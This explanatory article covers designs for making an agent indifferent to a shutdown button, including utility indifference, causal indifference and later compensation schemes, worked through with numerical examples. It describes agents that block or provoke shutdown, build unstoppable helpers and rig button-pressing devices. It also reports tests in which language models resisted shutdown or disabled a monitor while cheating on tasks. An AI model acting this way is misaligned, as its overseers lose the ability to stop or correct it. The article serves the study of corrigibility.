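# Causal and logical counterfactuals for making an agent treat a shutdown button as beyond its influence

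## The shutdown button problem

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that stops when people tell it to, does nothing beforehand to keep them from telling it, and still gets useful work done in the meantime. It is a small part of the study of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Writers usually picture the signal to stop as a shutdown button, but any message that people can send and the agent can recognise would serve.

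An agent need not care about its own existence to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an undated page from a wiki on AI alignment, describes an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent expects fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prefer options that make this less likely. If designers add a shutdown routine to its code, an agent that can rewrite the code and understands the routine will remove it, because it expects the routine to reduce the number of paperclips. If designers instead make shutdown very rewarding to overcome this resistance, the agent has reason to get itself shut down, by pressing the button or by alarming people until they press it.

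In one family of proposals, the agent evaluates its options as if nothing it did could change whether anyone presses the button, so it has no motive to prevent a press or to cause one. The proposals implement this assumption in different ways, and each has known failures. The field is small, and researchers have done much of the work in forum posts and comments.

Tests on language models give some reason to take the worry seriously. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept solving problems in about nine runs out of ten after a warning that the next step would shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the same behaviour in one model to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and reports that the behaviour stopped once the prompt gave shutdown priority.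 More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent stop requests to seven current models during software tasks, and the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for self-preservation in systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". None of these models was built to treat a button as beyond its influence, so the results don't test the designs discussed here.

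### The three-step model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) gave the problem the form from which the later proposals start. In its model, the agent first takes an action from a finite list. People then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, which shows whether they pressed it. The agent then takes a second and final action.

For each first action, the agent assigns a probability to each observation it might make, and therefore to the button being pressed. The problem arises because these probabilities can depend on the first action. Working backwards, the agent finds the best second action for each combination of first action and observation, then takes the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will follow with the best second action.

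The designers give the agent two goals. The normal utility, U_N, is what the agent should pursue while nobody has pressed the button. Soares and his co-authors describe it as the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, which may be flawed and can't be trusted, so they include a button. The shutdown utility, U_S, is a goal that the agent meets best by shutting down safely. The paper takes U_S as given and admits that this is unrealistic. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its heavy machinery as soon as the signal came. If it first had to take down everything it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

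The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function U that meets five demands. In plain words:

1. If people press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. The agent builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect the agent pursues U_N.

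The third demand matters because an agent that wants to be shut down can be dangerous, even though it may seem harmless. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent may have no way of reaching the button, in which case its best plan is to do something bad enough that the programmers press it. Thorstad leaves this demand out of his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is wrong for an agent to invite shutdown when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe. His reason is fair for an agent that truthfully reports a danger, but not for one that creates a danger to get itself shut down.

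The fourth and fifth demands are in tension. Making sure that every new piece of software obeys the button takes time and computing power, and an agent that pursues U_N "in every other respect" needs to know how much of both to use. Telling it to preserve the button regardless of the resources required would be a mistake, because it could then spend its time repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The paper does not specify the right amount, and it offers no utility function that meets all five demands.

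The paper rejects two simpler remedies, adding a penalty to the utility function for deceiving people and adding one for blocking the button. An agent that expects the programmers to change its goals still gains by misleading them, and a penalty only leads it to search for ways to mislead them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. The paper argues that a design that runs such a search is already bad, even if the search finds nothing.

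The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want, so that a request to stop counts as information. A commenter on *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that explains the 2015 paper, defends this approach on the grounds that the agent can infer from a genuine request that it has probably misjudged human values, but learns nothing from a request it has forged or provoked, and so has no use for one. Thorstad similarly argues that an emphatic request is credible evidence of a disaster ahead, and that many agents would prefer to shut down once they had taken it into account. The 2015 paper's counterexample is an agent whose uncertain goal is to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. It would willingly study whether opiates or stimulants give more satisfaction, but would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them. The disagreement is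 over how wrong the agent's understanding of human wishes might be. If that understanding is roughly right, the agent will interpret a stop request correctly, but the button is meant for the case in which it is badly wrong. Even the commenter grants that this kind of obedience ends once the agent is certain that it understands human values better than people do.

### Four first moves

To see the incentives, suppose that the agent has four possible first moves. It can get on with its work, block the button, provoke people into pressing the button, or build a helper that speeds up the work but that nobody can stop. Blocking the button or provoking a press would set the work back somewhat. For each move, the table gives the chance of a press, the value of U_N if nobody presses the button, and the value of U_S if somebody does. Both values assume that the agent then takes the best second action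 available.

| First move | Chance of a press | U_N, no press | U_S, after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.4 | 10 | 5 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 9 | 5 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| Build an unstoppable helper | 0.4 | 11 | 0 |

The helper's U_S is 0 because the agent cannot shut down safely while the helper runs on.

The obvious way to combine the two goals is to switch between them. U equals U_N if nobody presses and U_S if somebody does, so that a move's score is

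score = (chance of no press × U_N) + (chance of a press × U_S).

Working scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and blocking scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. Provoking scores 5.4, and the helper scores 6.6. The agent therefore blocks the button, because doing so lowers its normal utility only from 10 to 9 while reducing the probability of the outcome worth 5 from 0.4 to 0.1.

Designers who saw this might conclude that they had made shutdown too unattractive. Suppose they raise the value of safe shutdown from 5 to 20 for the first three moves. The helper's entry stays at 0 because the helper still rules out a safe shutdown.

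| First move | Score, safe shutdown worth 5 | Score, safe shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 14 |
| Block the button | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 5.4 | 18.9 |
| Build an unstoppable helper | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Blocking the button is no longer attractive, and provoking a press now scores far higher. The agent doesn't do the plain work its designers wanted in either case. It does avoid the helper both times, because under plain switching it accounts for the chance of a press, in which case it would score nothing. Some of the repairs proposed later lose this advantage.

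### The general result

Soares and colleagues prove that the problem does not depend on one particular set of numbers. In their theorems, c is the value of a safe shutdown. Theorem 1 considers an action that scores lower on U_N than the default action and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers this action to the default whenever c is below some threshold. Theorem 2 considers an action that also scores lower on U_N but makes a press more likely. The agent prefers it to the default whenever c is above some threshold.

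The proof consists of weighing one product against another. Blocking raises the chance of no press by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9, and each bit of that extra chance replaces an outcome worth c with an outcome worth 9. The price is one unit of U_N, which the agent pays in the 60% of cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. It blocks if

0.3 × (9 − c) > 0.6 × 1,

which holds when c is less than 7. Provoking raises the chance of a press by 0.5, so the agent provokes if

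0.5 × (c − 9) > 0.6 × 1,

which holds when c is more than 10.2. However costly the manipulation, some value of c is low enough, or high enough, to make it pay.

When c is between 7 and 10.2, the agent does its work. For the simplest version of the model, the paper proposes a solution of this kind, which sets c equal to the highest normal utility available. Without the helper that is 10, and working then scores 10, against 9.1 for blocking and 9.9 for provoking. The margin over provoking is thin and depends on what else the agent could do. If the designers count the helper among the options and set c to 11, the helper's normal utility, provoking scores 10.8 and working only 10.4.

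The safe range for c also shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating people. If blocking and provoking each lose it a tenth of a unit instead of a whole one, c has to lie between 9.7 and 10.02. A capable agent would presumably find easy ways to influence people, so the designers would have to set c almost exactly and keep adjusting it as the agent's prospects changed. In the paper's example, an agent that wins the lottery suddenly expects much more utility from carrying on, so a value of c that was right before the win now gives it a reason to protect itself. This problem motivates utility indifference, which compensates the agent when the button is pressed by an amount that changes with its prospects.

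This argument requires no special theory of artificial agents, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* makes it with a gambler in a casino. A fair coin flip that pays either $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. The gambler should swap it for a 75% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $10, which is worth $70, even though the top prize is lower. If both outcomes pay $100, he will not give up a cent to change the odds. An agent that maximises expected utility treats the button in the same way. If it expects more utility from one state of the button than from the other, it may give up some utility to make the better state more likely.

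The theorems cover less than the word "manipulation" might suggest, because they concern only actions that both lower U_N and change the chance of a press. As the 2015 paper notes, an innocent action can do both. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its helper obey the button may reassure the programmers, who then press it less often. Some manipulative actions fall outside this class, and these matter a good deal for utility indifference.

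### Conditioning and intervention

Both thresholds arise because the chance of a press differs from row to row. Suppose that the agent used the same chance, say 0.4, for every move. Working would still score 8, while blocking and provoking would both fall to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. With safe shutdown worth 20 the figures would be 14 and 13.4. Working wins in both cases, and the value of safe shutdown has dropped out of the comparison, since it adds the same amount to all three scores. This is the central idea of the whole family of proposals: evaluate each action as if the press did not depend on it. (How the unstoppable helper fares depends on which chance the designers fix.)

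Arbital describes this way of scoring as an ad hoc departure from ordinary expected utility, in which an agent uses the probabilities it actually believes, and warns that the change may disrupt other parts of the agent's reasoning. The result depends heavily on how the agent supposes that the button is in a certain state, and there are two standard ways to do this.

A drop in air pressure causes the mercury in a barometer to fall and tends to cause a storm soon afterwards, but the barometer does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this example from Jeffrey (1969). Suppose that the pressure drops on 20 days out of 100, that the barometer falls on exactly those days, and that a storm follows on 16 of them. Of the other 80 days, 4 are stormy.

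Someone who sees that the barometer is low should expect a storm with probability 0.8, because 16 of the 20 days with a low barometer had storms. This calculation is called conditioning, and it treats the low reading as evidence for everything that usually goes with it. If someone instead pushes the column down by hand, the probability of a storm stays at 0.2, the rate across all 100 days. This is an intervention, usually written do(barometer = low). To compute its effects, one sets the variable to the chosen value from outside the model and cuts the link from its ordinary causes, so that the barometer's position no longer carries any information about the air pressure.

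The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes two books as particularly influential in developing causal models, one by Judea Pearl (2009) and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines (2000). Christopher Meek and Glymour applied the distinction between conditioning and intervening to decision theory in a 1994 paper, which *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) discusses.

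Like a barometer reading, the state of the shutdown button is evidence about the world. People will most often press it because something has gone wrong. An agent that conditions on the button being unpressed therefore considers only cases in which people saw no cause for alarm, and in most of these the work has gone well. An agent that intervenes with do(button = unpressed) supposes that the button stays unpressed whatever people have seen, so it learns nothing from this about how the work is going.

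The table of four moves cannot show this difference because it gives only one figure for U_N in each row. In a fuller description, the 10 for working would be an average over good and bad days. If people press the button mostly on bad days, the average over cases without a press is higher than the average over all cases, so an agent that conditions can raise its score by arranging for presses to fall on bad days. Utility indifference, as defined in "Corrigibility" (2015), conditions on whether the button is pressed, while causal indifference, a later proposal that takes a weighted sum of U_N and U_S, intervenes on the button. "Corrigibility" suggests that some form of counterfactual reasoning might repair the faults of conditioning, but leaves the investigation to others.

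### Supposing without believing

These agents are not designed to believe that the button does not work or that nobody will ever touch it, though it is easy to describe them that way. An agent that literally believed this would be poorly engineered. It would plan badly around the people who oversee it, because it would expect them never to do something that they sometimes do. If someone did press the button, the agent would observe an event to which it had assigned probability zero, and the ordinary rule for updating beliefs is undefined for such events. The agent might well conclude that its sensor was broken.

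A decision rule can use the supposition without any such belief. In the three-step model, an agent with utility indifference keeps accurate probabilities for every observation, including a press of the button. It can predict that people will press the button with probability 0.4, and if they do, it observes the press and switches to U_S. The agent uses the supposition only to score its first move. Similarly, a juror told to disregard a confession remembers it and may believe it, but she tries to reach the verdict she would have reached without it.

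A utility-indifferent agent knows that the button might be pressed, but it may act the same as an agent that falsely believes it won't be. Soares and colleagues prove that their utility-indifferent agent picks its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure that the button would not be pressed. If that false certainty would lead a U_N-maximiser to take a bad gamble, the utility-indifferent agent takes the same gamble despite having accurate beliefs about the odds.

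## Acting as if the button will not be pressed

Stuart Armstrong (2010) proposed the first version of utility indifference in a short technical report, *Utility indifference*. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. A clever AI would take control of the explosives or the person before defecting. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably leave both alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

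Designers can't write this equality in by hand. They would have to know how much the AI valued defection, and if they knew that, they could set the value to zero. Armstrong's method calculates this value from the AI's own utility function. It starts from a random event X with two outcomes, one of which very probably sets off the explosives, and groups the possible worlds by their history up to X. Within each group, it adds the same amount to the utility of every world with the explosive outcome, so that these worlds are worth as much on average as the others. Before X, the AI then makes the same decisions however likely an explosion is.

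Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement so that its probability would stay constant and the AI would not become certain of the explosive outcome. An AI that was certain of that outcome would have to divide zero by zero to work out the correction. A person's decision to press a button doesn't provide these safeguards, because the agent can influence the decision and may be able to predict it.

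### The compensation formula

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to such a button. If nobody presses, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation f(a), which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E[U_N | unpressed, a] is the normal utility the agent expects after action a, averaged over the cases where the button stays unpressed. The first term adds what the agent could have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a) is a constant. The agent therefore chooses the second action that is best for U_S, so it shuts down.

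The effect on the first action follows in three lines:

E[U | a] = P(unpressed | a) × E[U_N | unpressed, a] + P(pressed | a) × (E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a))

= P(unpressed | a) × E[U_N | unpressed, a] + P(pressed | a) × E[U_N | unpressed, a]

= E[U_N | unpressed, a]

The second line substitutes the definition of f(a), and the third uses the fact that the two probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a press and the value of shutdown no longer appear, so the agent chooses as if the button could not be pressed.

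For the four first moves considered earlier, the formula gives these scores:

| First move | U_N, no press | U_S, after a press | Compensation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Build an unstoppable helper | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Blocking and provoking now each score one unit less than working, and the designers no longer have to tune the value of shutdown. If they raise that value from 5 to 20, the compensation for working falls from 5 to −10 and the score stays at 10. If the agent wins the lottery, the compensation rises with its prospects. But the agent builds the unstoppable helper, which it avoided under plain switching.

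### Helpers and the upkeep of the button

Under plain switching, the risk of a press lowered the helper's score to 6.6. The compensation makes up for this loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss in U_S for any gain in U_N, however small. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It will spend no time making the machines halt on command, even if U_S includes a severe penalty for machines that fail to stop.

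Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, an argument it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Over a series of decisions, the agent has to recalculate its compensation as its prospects change. If its present utility function leaves out the later recalculations, the agent disapproves of what its future versions will do. If the function includes them, any step that makes shutdown go worse also raises the compensation, so an agent that can rewrite itself has no reason to keep its shutdown routine. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might undermine its indifference, for instance by placing more value on defection in worlds where X never happens. Soares and colleagues report that a later version of Armstrong's technique avoids the neglect of helpers but still leads the agent to take bad gambles as if it held false beliefs.

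The agent has no reason to maintain the button, just as it has no reason to build obedient helpers. It will sacrifice nothing to break the button or to repair it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a trivial difference in reward can then decide whether a system allows shutdown. The paper uses a cruder compensation, equal to the reward the system expects once it has reached a state in which people can stop it. The system lets people shut it down if avoiding that state would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids shutdown if avoiding that state would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else.

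According to Carey, making the indifference exact doesn't help much, because an exactly indifferent agent often has no preferred action. The designers could tell it to break ties by deferring to people, but it would then defer whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, leaving little point in giving it autonomy.

### Managing the news

The proof that the agent won't give up utility to change the chance of a press applies to actions that lower E[U_N | unpressed, a]. But an agent can raise this quantity without improving any outcome, by choosing the cases in which the button stays unpressed.

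Suppose that a project yields 10 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances, and that people sometimes press the button for unrelated reasons. The agent can give up 1 point to build a device that presses the button if the project fails. Without the device, the average score in the unpressed cases is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the device, the button stays unpressed only if the project succeeds, so the average score in those cases is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent therefore builds the device, although the project still fails half the time.

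The extra utility comes from the compensation. If shutdown is worth 5, the agent receives another 9 − 5 = 4 after a failure, ending up with 9, the same as if the project had succeeded. The agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility for the device, and more for a riskier project. If the project had only a 1% chance of success, it would be worth 0.1 without the device and still 9 with it, so the agent would prefer this gamble to a safe project worth 8.

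In the example by Soares and colleagues, the agent bets on a coin and builds a small mechanical arm, at no loss to itself, that presses the button if the coin comes up tails. They warn that the same incentive could produce an agent that takes wild gambles and has itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to provoking a press after every disappointing outcome. The formula can also give the agent a reason to prevent presses. If the programmers were likely to shut the agent down after an event that U_N counts as very good news, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers.

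Arbital describes such an agent as using the button as an "outcome pump", an imaginary machine that makes unlikely things happen. Its examples concern a related design, which gives the unpressed case a fixed weight of 0.75 and the pressed case 0.25 but still uses conditioning. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid misses whenever the button stays unpressed, so the agent behaves as if its commitment had made a strike less likely. The agent would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Under the compensation formula, the unpressed case in effect has a weight of 1, so the agent would act as if the ticket were certain to win.

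Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The counterfactual reasoning they suggest as a repair would help here, since an agent that intervened on the button would score the device at only 4. They expect the neglect of helpers to be harder to repair, because the refund that causes it is central to how the formula balances the two cases.

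### Disbelief and indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a coin to compare disbelief in an event with indifference to it. An agent convinced the coin cannot land heads will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because in that case its bet does not affect its reward.

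The comparison is limited to events that Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable, meaning that nothing the agent does can change their probability. Let q be the probability that the event does not happen, V the reward that the agent expects if it doesn't, and k the fixed reward if it does. The disbelieving agent maximises V. The indifferent agent maximises

q × V + (1 − q) × k.

If q is the same for every plan, the two agents rank all plans in the same order, whatever the value of k.

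A shutdown button is riggable, so q varies from plan to plan, and a fixed k again makes the shutdown value too low or too high. The compensation formula replaces k with V. Since q × V + (1 − q) × V = V, the two agents now agree even about events they can influence.

They also make the same mistakes. A disbelieving agent that had built the device from the project example would know that failure triggers a press. It would also be certain that no press will come, so it would conclude that the project must succeed.

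### Compensation over many time steps

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method to agents that act over many time steps and tests it in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars, and from then on the agent loses 2 for each one it builds. In any step, the agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or a later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbies to delay the press.

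In this factory, the formula of Soares and colleagues divides by zero, as Armstrong had feared. The simulated agent predicts with certainty that the button will be pressed, so the expected utility if the button is not pressed is undefined. Holtman set the undefined value to zero in the simulator, and the agent kept lobbying.

Holtman's own correction avoids the problem because it does not condition on the button. When the button is pressed, the agent calculates the correction by taking the value that an agent with the normal goal could still achieve from the current state and subtracting the value that an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve from that state. With this correction, the simulated agent stopped lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compares, from weak to very strong.

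Calculating the compensation this late also removes most of the benefit of managing the news, because the agent already knows the bad news by then. In the project example, a failed project with the device is worth −1 under the normal goal whether or not anyone presses the button. The device therefore scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, and the agent doesn't build it.

Holtman also simulated a gamble that would either double production or reduce it to zero, and that came with a free button-pressing arm. Under the older formula, the agent took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. With the new correction, it did so only when the chance was at least 50%, but it still ignored the arm, so it could cause its own shutdown as a side effect of a good bet. In another simulation, the agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production in that step by 1%, and left it alone when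 doing so would have lowered production by 1%. Holtman proposes designing the button so that tampering always leaves the agent worse off.

Holtman attributes part of the earlier result about helpers to a model that places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In Holtman's model, the agent can rewrite its own goal, but it has a reason to protect the shutdown part as long as the button might be pressed. The correction subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would achieve, so it doesn't make up for the loss if the goal has been damaged.

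This protection doesn't extend to separate helpers. The agent was indifferent between building a second assembly line that obeyed a stop signal and an equally priced one that did not. Holtman therefore added a large penalty for any state from which an agent with the shutdown goal could not reach a minimum score. The penalty ruled out the line that ignored the signal, but it would not rule out a helper that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars.

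Acting as if the button will not be pressed is also wasteful. Holtman's agent knows exactly when people will press the button, yet one step before the press it stops production to install better equipment for making petrol cars and never uses that equipment.

The minus sign also causes a problem here, which Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent can build a device that checks which goal is running in its hardware and cripples electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown goal. The real agent runs the combined goal, so the device cripples production only in the hypothetical world that the agent uses to calculate the subtracted amount. This makes the subtracted amount smaller and the compensation larger, which gives the agent a reason to lobby for an early press. Holtman fixes this by keeping the combined goal in the hardware in the hypothetical worlds too, so the device never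 finds the pure shutdown goal there.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, drops the payment after a press and rewards the agent when it chooses an action. Each choice has two parts, what to do and whether to accept a request to stop or to change goals that arrives in the meantime. Refusing costs nothing. The reward is

Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts,

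where Q is the long-run value of the action under the normal goal, on the assumption that the agent refuses any request, and δ is a small bonus. Hudson's agent is myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its present choice.

For any given action, accepting beats refusing by δ. Blocking the button wastes effort, because Q is already calculated as if the agent could refuse without penalty. Provoking a press gains nothing either, because the agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives. If δ is 0.1 and Q takes the table's values of U_N, working scores 10.1, while blocking and provoking each score 9.1. In the project example, using the device lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.1, because refusing a request does not turn a failed project into a successful one.

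The unstoppable helper scores 11.1, so the basic version shares the weakness of the compensation formula. Hudson's extension also lets the agent refuse requests on behalf of its helpers, and subtracts a large penalty from any action that creates a helper that is not itself corrigible. The designers need a list of such actions. Hudson leaves open how to compile it, but suggests as a stopgap that it include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The agent also remains indifferent between allowing a request and blocking it if blocking would not lower its score, so Hudson, like Holtman, asks designers to ensure that interference lowers the score at least slightly.

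Hudson tested the method on small simulated agents that had to cross a tile that requested shutdown 90% of the time. When every shutdown tile was active, agents trained with the transformed reward accepted shutdown in 89% of runs. None of the four other training methods exceeded 10%, including one that gave a large reward for shutting down. In a second simulation, agents gathered fruit and could accept a change of goal. There, a large reward for accepting worked about as well as Hudson's method.

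In a further test, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Models that had the plain goal of passing and knew they could disable the monitor disabled it in 73% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1% of cases, though they still cheated in about 90%. Because the prompt stated the goal outright, this result shows that the models could follow such a goal, but not whether training would give them one.

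## Acting as if the button's state is set from outside

Most failures of the compensation formula arise because it conditions on the button being unpressed and subtracts the value of shutdown. Causal indifference changes both features. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score on

q × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)],

where q is a weight between 0 and 1 that, in the simplest version, the designers fix in advance. The first expectation measures how well the plan would serve the normal goal if something held the button up, and the second how well it would serve the shutdown goal if something held the button down.

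The agent still obeys the button. Its plan includes a second action for each state of the button, and the action it takes after a press affects only the U_S term. The best plan is therefore to shut down after a press and pursue U_N otherwise.

### Why influencing the button gains nothing

Let a be the agent's first action, and let w be the circumstances in which people decide whether to press, such as the success or failure of a project. Let u_N(a, w) be the normal utility that results if the button stays up, and u_S(a, w) the shutdown utility that results if it goes down. The two expectations are then

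E[U_N | do(unpressed), a] = Σ P(w | a) × u_N(a, w)

E[U_S | do(pressed), a] = Σ P(w | a) × u_S(a, w),

where each sum runs over all possible circumstances. The chance that people press in circumstances w appears in neither line. If two actions differ only in that chance, they have the same score for every value of q. If one of them also costs c units of U_N, its score is lower by q × c, so the agent will not pay anything to prevent a press or to bring one about.

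Conditioning lets this chance back in. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | unpressed, a) = P(w | a) × P(unpressed | w, a) / P(unpressed | a),

so an agent that conditions can change the weight of each circumstance by changing how likely a press is in it. The device that presses the button when a project fails works in this way. An agent that intervenes keeps failure at its true probability of 0.5, so its U_N term is 4 with the device and 5 without it.

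In a causal graph of the three-step model, arrows run from the first action and the circumstances to the button, from the button to the second action, and from the circumstances and both actions to the outcome. An ordinary agent can benefit from its first action's direct effect on the outcome and from its effect on the button. The intervention removes the arrows into the button but keeps the arrow from the button to the second action, so the agent responds to a press but has nothing to gain from influencing whether the button is pressed.

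In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) draw the standard problem as a chain from the agent's first decision to the human's request, then to the second decision, to shutdown, and to the human's utility. Their graph of causal indifference has no arrow from the first decision to the request. The agent's reward comes from a parallel copy of the chain, in which the request has a preset value.

### Choosing the weight

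The table of first moves lists one figure for each goal, so holding the button up or down changes only the weights, not those figures.

| First move | U_N, button held up | U_S, button held down | Score at q = 0.5 | Score at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Block the button | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Build an unstoppable helper | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |

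With equal weights, the agent does its work. Working scores higher than blocking or provoking at every q above zero, even if the designers raise the value of safe shutdown from 5 to 20. That change made an agent under plain switching provoke a press. Here, with the higher value and q = 0.5, working scores 15 and provoking scores 14.5.

The helper is a different matter. It gains 1 unit of U_N and loses 5 units of U_S, so the agent builds it when

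q × 1 > (1 − q) × 5,

which holds when q exceeds 5/6. At q = 0.9 the agent builds it. Causal indifference therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid unstoppable helpers, but only a reason of a certain size.

A very low q causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent could spend much of its time rehearsing its own shutdown, which would lower U_N from 10 to 6 and raise U_S from 5 to 6. It would do so whenever q was below 0.2. The designers have to decide how much normal work a better shutdown is worth, a question "Corrigibility" left open when it asked for both obedient helpers and undiminished work. They can answer it through q or through the scale of U_S, since doubling U_S at q = 1/2 has the same effect as lowering q to 1/3.

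The threshold depends on the stakes, so no single answer suits every decision. If the helper raised U_N to 20 instead of 11, it would score 10 at q = 0.5 and the agent would build it. In 2014, a reader of the corrigibility paper described an extreme case in which an agent concludes that it must take over the world to save it, starts building an army of helpers, and decides that making them obedient is not worth the added risk of failure. The reader proposed a U_S that penalises large failures of obedience more heavily than small ones. Soares agreed with the concern and replied that specifying U_S is "really hard".

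### The formula of 2014

That exchange comes from the comment thread where the idea developed, under the forum post that announced "Corrigibility". One reader proposed calculating the compensation after the button is pressed, based on what an agent with the normal goal could still achieve then. Holtman later used much the same correction, which still subtracts the value of shutdown.

Another reader then proposed that the agent should choose its first action as if it would have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever it went on to observe. The utility in this version is

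(1 − p) × U_N + p × (the best U_S still available), if nobody presses

p × U_S + (1 − p) × (the best U_N still available), if somebody does.

For any given observation, the two lines have the same value once the agent takes its best second action, so the agent is indifferent to whether that observation counts as a press.

Soares replied that he and his colleagues had found something similar a little earlier. He restated the idea with causal interventions and left out the weights, since the scale of U_S can do their job:

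U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)], if nobody presses

U_S + E[U_N | do(unpressed)], if somebody does.

The second term in each line is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second action, so the agent obeys the button. The formula gives 15, 14, 14 and 11 for the four first moves, twice the scores at q = 0.5. Soares warned that he was not too confident in the formula, because his group had taken a while to notice that their first version rewarded managing the news.

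His formula rewards it too. In the project example, let a safe shutdown be worth 5 and let people press for unrelated reasons in 40% of cases. Without the device, the score is 0.6 × (5 + 5) + 0.4 × (5 + 5) = 10. With the device, the button stays up only if the project succeeds and nobody presses for another reason, which happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. The score is then

0.3 × (9 + 5) + 0.7 × (5 + 4) = 10.5.

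If the device also keeps people from pressing after a success, so that they press exactly when the project fails, the score rises to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 9 = 11.5. The agent builds the device in either version.

The formula intervenes only for the case that does not occur. In the case that does occur, the agent receives the ordinary utility, with everything that the state of the button is evidence for. Rearranging the terms makes the leak visible. The score equals the purely causal sum, E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)], plus

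P(unpressed) × (E[U_N | unpressed] − E[U_N | do(unpressed)])

and a matching term for U_S and a press. With the device, the causal sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and the extra term for U_N is 0.3 × (9 − 4) = 1.5. The matching term is zero here, but in other cases it would reward the agent for having presses fall when shutdown goes well.

The pure rule has neither extra term and rejects the device. The second reader's version also rejects it, since at p = 0.5 the device scores 4.5 and doing without it scores 5. Participants in the thread later found that an outsider could exploit Soares's formula by offering the agent deals that depend on the button.

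### Factoring out the button

Designers can choose the weight q themselves or take it from the agent's own behaviour, as Taylor (2016) does in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The aim is to maximise some quantity while ignoring any effect an action has through a chosen channel, here the button. Chris Olah had the original idea, and Taylor helped to formalise it.

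The calculation draws two actions separately. The first comes from the agent's actual behaviour and determines whether people press the button. The second comes from the behaviour being evaluated and determines everything else, with the button held in the state set by the first. The agent's behaviour is optimal if no alternative would score higher while the button still responded to the actual behaviour. This condition resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some behaviour meets the condition, provided that the agent can choose at random.

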